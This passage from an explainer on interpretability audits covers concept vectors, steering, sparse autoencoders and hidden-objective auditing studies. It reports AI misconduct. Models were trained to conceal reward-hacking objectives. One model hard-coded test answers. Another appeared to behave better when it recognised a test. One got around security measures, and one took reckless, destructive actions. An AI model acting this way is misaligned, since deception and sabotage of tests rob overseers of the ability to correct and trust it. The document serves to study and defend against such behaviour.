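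The researchers also use this map to compare a network with a list of requirements. For melanoma, the list comes from a rule doctors use, which covers features such as asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour. Components that influence the diagnosis but match nothing on the list become candidates for inspection, so the researchers can notice an artefact even if nobody thought to name it.

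This makes it easier to decide where to look, but the labels can mislead for two reasons. A component's strongest examples may not represent everything else that activates it, and CLIP may not recognise a specialist feature. If CLIP places a ruler's markings close to "irregular border", a component that responds to those markings will seem to meet the requirement. A flagged component is best treated as a lead and tested by changing the suspected feature in real images.

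### Concepts nobody tested

Supervised audits can miss faults that nobody thought to test for. Kim and colleagues tested gender and race concepts because they suspected a bias. They found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to a photograph classifier's "apron" class, and that a concept for one race was relevant to "ping-pong ball". An earlier study by other researchers had linked ping-pong balls to race.

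The retinopathy audits tested only signs of disease, so they could not show whether a network also recognised the source of an image. In the data that Storås and Sundgaard used, about half of the images in one dataset had a grade of 3 or 4, compared with under 5% in the largest one. A network that could tell the datasets apart, perhaps from the camera or the lighting, could have used this as a shortcut to predict the grade. The study gives no evidence that their network did this, but the scores for six medical signs would look reassuring either way. Testing each dataset as a concept would be a simple addition.

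An open-ended search can find concepts that a predefined list leaves out. In a study described by Rahman and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues generated altered images for five skin classifiers and asked dermatologists what had changed. The classifiers used patterns of pigment, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A list drawn from medical guidelines probably wouldn't include the last two, but an analyst who knows about them can now train vectors for them and check other networks.

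## How are concept embeddings used to audit language models?

Language model auditors often look for traits and intentions, such as a habit of flattering users or a hidden goal. An annotator can't outline flattery the way they would outline a wheel in an image, and flattery may run through a whole reply.

Every layer of a language model outputs one activation vector per token, so the analyst has to choose a token as well as a layer. The model processes text from left to right, so a token's activations contain no information about the words after it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) compare "The bar closes at 4" with "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences, so no probe could use them to tell the two kinds of bar apart. Analysts often read the last token instead, because by then the model has processed the whole text. Others combine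 the readings from all tokens, for example by taking the highest.

### From two prompts to a vector

Many concept vectors for language models come from contrasting prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes this method for "persona vectors", which represent character traits. For sycophancy, the procedure looks like this:

1. Give a language model a description of the trait, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery". Have it write pairs of system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it.
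2. Ask the model under study the same questions under both kinds of prompt, and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract one average from the other.

The result is a mean-difference vector. Suppose a layer has three activations, which average (4, 3, 1) under the flattering prompts and (1, −1, 1) under the others. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The reading v·z then averages 4.8 for flattering replies and −0.2 for the others.

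The analyst monitors the model by computing the same reading for new replies. A reply with average activations (2, 1, 5) has a reading of 2.0, a little less than halfway between the two averages. The analyst steers the model away from flattery by subtracting 2.2v, which gives (0.68, −0.76, 5) and a reading of −0.2. Adding a positive multiple of v would make the model more flattering. Analysts often make the change at every token. Each new token also depends on the earlier ones, so the effect of a small change can build up over a long reply.

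Using the same questions under both prompts cancels out the questions' subject matter, but the difference still contains everything else that the prompts change, which may include the length or enthusiasm of the replies. The vector may also partly represent the presence of an instruction to flatter. It could then miss a model that flatters without being told to, which is the case an auditor cares about. Testing the vector on flattering replies that the model gave without such an instruction would help rule this out.

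*PERSONA* (2026) tested whether personality vectors depend on which language model writes the prompts. On LLaMA-3-8B, the vectors still worked well when small open models wrote the prompts. This makes it less likely that the vectors reflect the quirks of one model's prompts, but they could still depend on the prompts being instructions, because all of them were.

### Steering compared with asking

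*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether concept vectors can get a model to write about something, such as baseball, as well as simply asking it to. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the automatic labels of an existing sparse autoencoder's dictionary. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 replies that contained it, and the model under study wrote 72 ordinary replies as negatives. The detection test also included difficult negatives, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

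For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a rating of 0 on any point gives a score of 0, so a reply that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0. The table shows averages over the four layers. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

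| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector jointly for detection and steering. It performed almost as well as prompting in one layer of the smaller model, but prompting improved greatly on the larger model and ReFT-r1 did not. With every vector method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

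The mean difference and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. This fits the results from image networks, where the direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one for changing it.

The detection scores need some caution because counting words reached 0.914 without using activations, so the words in a text were usually enough to identify these concepts. Flattery or deception may be much harder to detect. The sparse autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to choose entries, so bad labels caused much of its poor detection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. However, using labelled examples to choose entries did not improve steering.

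*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers an explanation by comparing the words that an entry's vector most directly promotes with both the text that activates the entry and the text the model writes when the entry is amplified. Entries whose promoted words matched the model's amplified output steered much better. Those whose promoted words matched the activating text were relatively ineffective, even if they seemed relevant to the concept. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) improves steering further by choosing entries according to how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the entries most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not always the best for steering, and suggests including related entries produced by feature splitting.

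Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels. They matched dictionary entries to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and then set the weight u of a matching entry to a chosen value α. They also added back the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to

z′ = z + (α − u)v

With tags from several of the forums, steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA result in *AxBench*, though prompting still worked better. But the comparison favours the new method, because it kept only the 50 best matches between dictionary entries and tags, while *AxBench* started from a fixed list of concepts. The newer result shows that well-labelled entries can steer a model, but it doesn't show that a dictionary has a suitable entry for any concept a user wants.

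Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in products. An auditor can use steering to check a label. If amplifying the "baseball" entry makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence for the label beyond the posts used to choose it.

### Known and unknown concepts

A sparse autoencoder might also help an analyst who has few labelled examples, since one of its dictionary entries may already represent the concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They selected the entries whose weights differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 entries, and trained a classifier on those weights.

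To make the comparison fair, the researchers imagined an analyst who tries several methods on validation data and keeps the best one for each task. They compared the test results of an analyst who had only five ordinary methods with those of one who also had the sparse autoencoder. With plenty of data on Gemma-2-9B, the analyst with the autoencoder chose it for 14 tasks but did slightly worse on average. The autoencoder also did not help on average when there were very few examples or the groups were very unequal in size. With deliberately wrong labels, it showed no advantage over logistic regression in a direct comparison.

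It also worked poorly when the text changed. An entry for "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 on the same scale as above. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the entry was not active on the French phrase at all. The entry depended on the English words, so an auditor who took it to represent the concept of a living room would have been wrong.

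The choice of baseline can make a method look better than it is. On 19.6% of 60 tasks, the autoencoder's classifier, which combined information from all tokens, beat ordinary methods that used only the last token. When the ordinary methods could also use all tokens, it beat them on 8.7% of tasks.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that such tests always start from a known concept. They argue that the autoencoder has an inherent disadvantage on these tasks because its reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations. In their view, its strength is finding concepts that nobody specified. For example, a researcher can use it to list named concepts that may predict clicks on news headlines, which a probe can't do.

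The distinction explains why the same tool can do badly in one study and well in another, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find an unexpected difference between texts by people and texts by ChatGPT. One dictionary entry separated the two groups fairly well, although it was mostly active on punctuation. It worked because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. But an ordinary probe led to the same finding. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

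A dictionary can still list several such shortcuts separately, whereas a probe merges them into one direction. We need tests in which the investigator doesn't know what to look for to find out whether that helps in practice.

### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether teams could detect a language model's hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this test as an auditing game. Marks and colleagues used documents to give the model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to measure. They used adversarial training to teach the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three detected it.

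Some of the techniques did not require activations. One made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and another had it continue raw text outside the chat format. Both may bring out information that the model conceals when it answers as an assistant. Three of the four teams found the objective, which shows that such an audit can work. The results don't show how much sparse autoencoders add to questioning the model or searching its training data, because a team that already knows the objective can't search for it again with one tool removed.

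Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and combined each with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each tool and made up to ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

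| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing raw text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and forcing the start of a reply, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, another language model wrote many prompts for the agent. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent rarely used them well.

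Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Taken together, the five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type, which had learned its behaviour from documents. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average.

A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case, where a model had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it also had the autoencoder. The autoencoder's active entries concerned regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. However, two of the techniques that need no activations succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

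In another case, the dictionary pointed to competitive programming problems, a good clue because the model had learned to cheat on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. But the agent instead asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

Steering towards honesty hindered the audit because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. A confession under steering is therefore weak evidence until an auditor finds the behaviour in the unsteered model.

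These results are the best available test of the discovery argument, and they don't support it strongly. However, the test may underestimate how useful sparse autoencoders are. The agent saw only the entries that were active on 50 general prompts, so it might have missed behaviours that depend on a special context. For example, one model gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and none of the tools that use activations helped to find this. A human team could have chosen its own prompts. The researchers who ran the test point out that they trained the behaviours in deliberately, which may make them easier to find than faults that develop on their own.

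### Words the model is disposed to use

Researchers at Anthropic have since developed a method that gives every concept a name from the start. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compute one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. Let z be the activations at some layer for one token, and let z_final be the activations of the last layer for the same token or a later one. The researchers average the derivatives of z_final with respect to z over many positions in 1,000 texts:

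J = average of ∂z_final/∂z

The model multiplies z_final by a matrix W to get a score for each vocabulary token. The concept vector v_t for token t is row t of WJ, where J is the average Jacobian of z_final with respect to the activation z. Apart from a final rescaling step, v_t is the average gradient of the token's score, so a high reading v_t·z means that activations like z tend to make the model produce t, now or later. This method, called the Jacobian lens, needs no labelled examples, but its basic form has no vector for a concept that takes more than one token to name.

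In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Meanwhile, "nine" had one of the highest readings in the middle layers, and "seven" did in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. In another experiment, the model had to think of a sport. "Soccer" had a high reading just before the answer, and when the researchers swapped the components for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

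They also tested how these vectors relate to vectors computed from contrasting prompts. For each concept, they recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this difference with 16 of the word vectors. The approximation accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but it contained most of what the model used to name the concept. Swapping this part between two concepts put the new concept in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remaining part, scaled to the same size.

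Some of this difference is built in, because the method chooses its vectors for their effect on words. It is still a reason for caution about contrast vectors, because most of such a vector may have little to do with what the model can report about the concept. The other 93% may matter for other things, since Gurnee and colleagues report that the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences when they suppressed the word components. An auditor who reads only these words could miss a lot.

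Anthropic's researchers also used the lens in safety audits of the company's own models. In a model trained to cater to the biases of reward models (the systems that score replies during training), the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In one trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests of Claude, it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the tests had missed.

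### Concept vectors in system cards

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, covers whether the model distinguishes tests from real use. A model that can tell the difference might behave better in what appears to be a test. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of being in a test and saw modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions.

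Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or it may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, and would do the same in real use. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right. He also notes that the steering reduced how often the model mentioned being in a test but had little effect on unspoken signs that it recognised one. The vectors may therefore have suppressed talk about tests more than recognition of them. Anthropic repeated the experiment with the same three contrast vectors on Claude Opus 4.7 and reported a slightly larger but still modest effect on deception.

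Anthropic has also used sparse autoencoders to monitor training. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. The system found episodes of manipulation and of getting around security measures. In one transcript, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

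The flagged transcript was worth reading, but this example isn't enough evidence for the label. An entry that responds to the word "dishonest" could represent talk about dishonesty in anyone's text, rather than anything that works like guilt. A better test would amplify the entry and check whether the model becomes less likely to bend the rules. The percentile is also weak evidence of how common misconduct is. If Anthropic computed it from the same transcripts, about 1% of them would exceed it for each entry even if all the transcripts were harmless.

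In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". Finding activations that distinguish forbidden from permitted actions would show that the information is present, but not that it affects the model's choices.

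Outsiders can only partly check these claims because Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models. They can test the Jacobian lens itself more easily. Gurnee and colleagues published readings for open models on the website Neuronpedia, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the research in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after several exchanges with one of the Anthropic researchers, who extended the report partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny was useful, but Anthropic still ran the experiments on Claude.

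*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the AI systems that evaluate Claude come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises that it is being tested. The critique considers some of the card's conclusions more confident than its methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.
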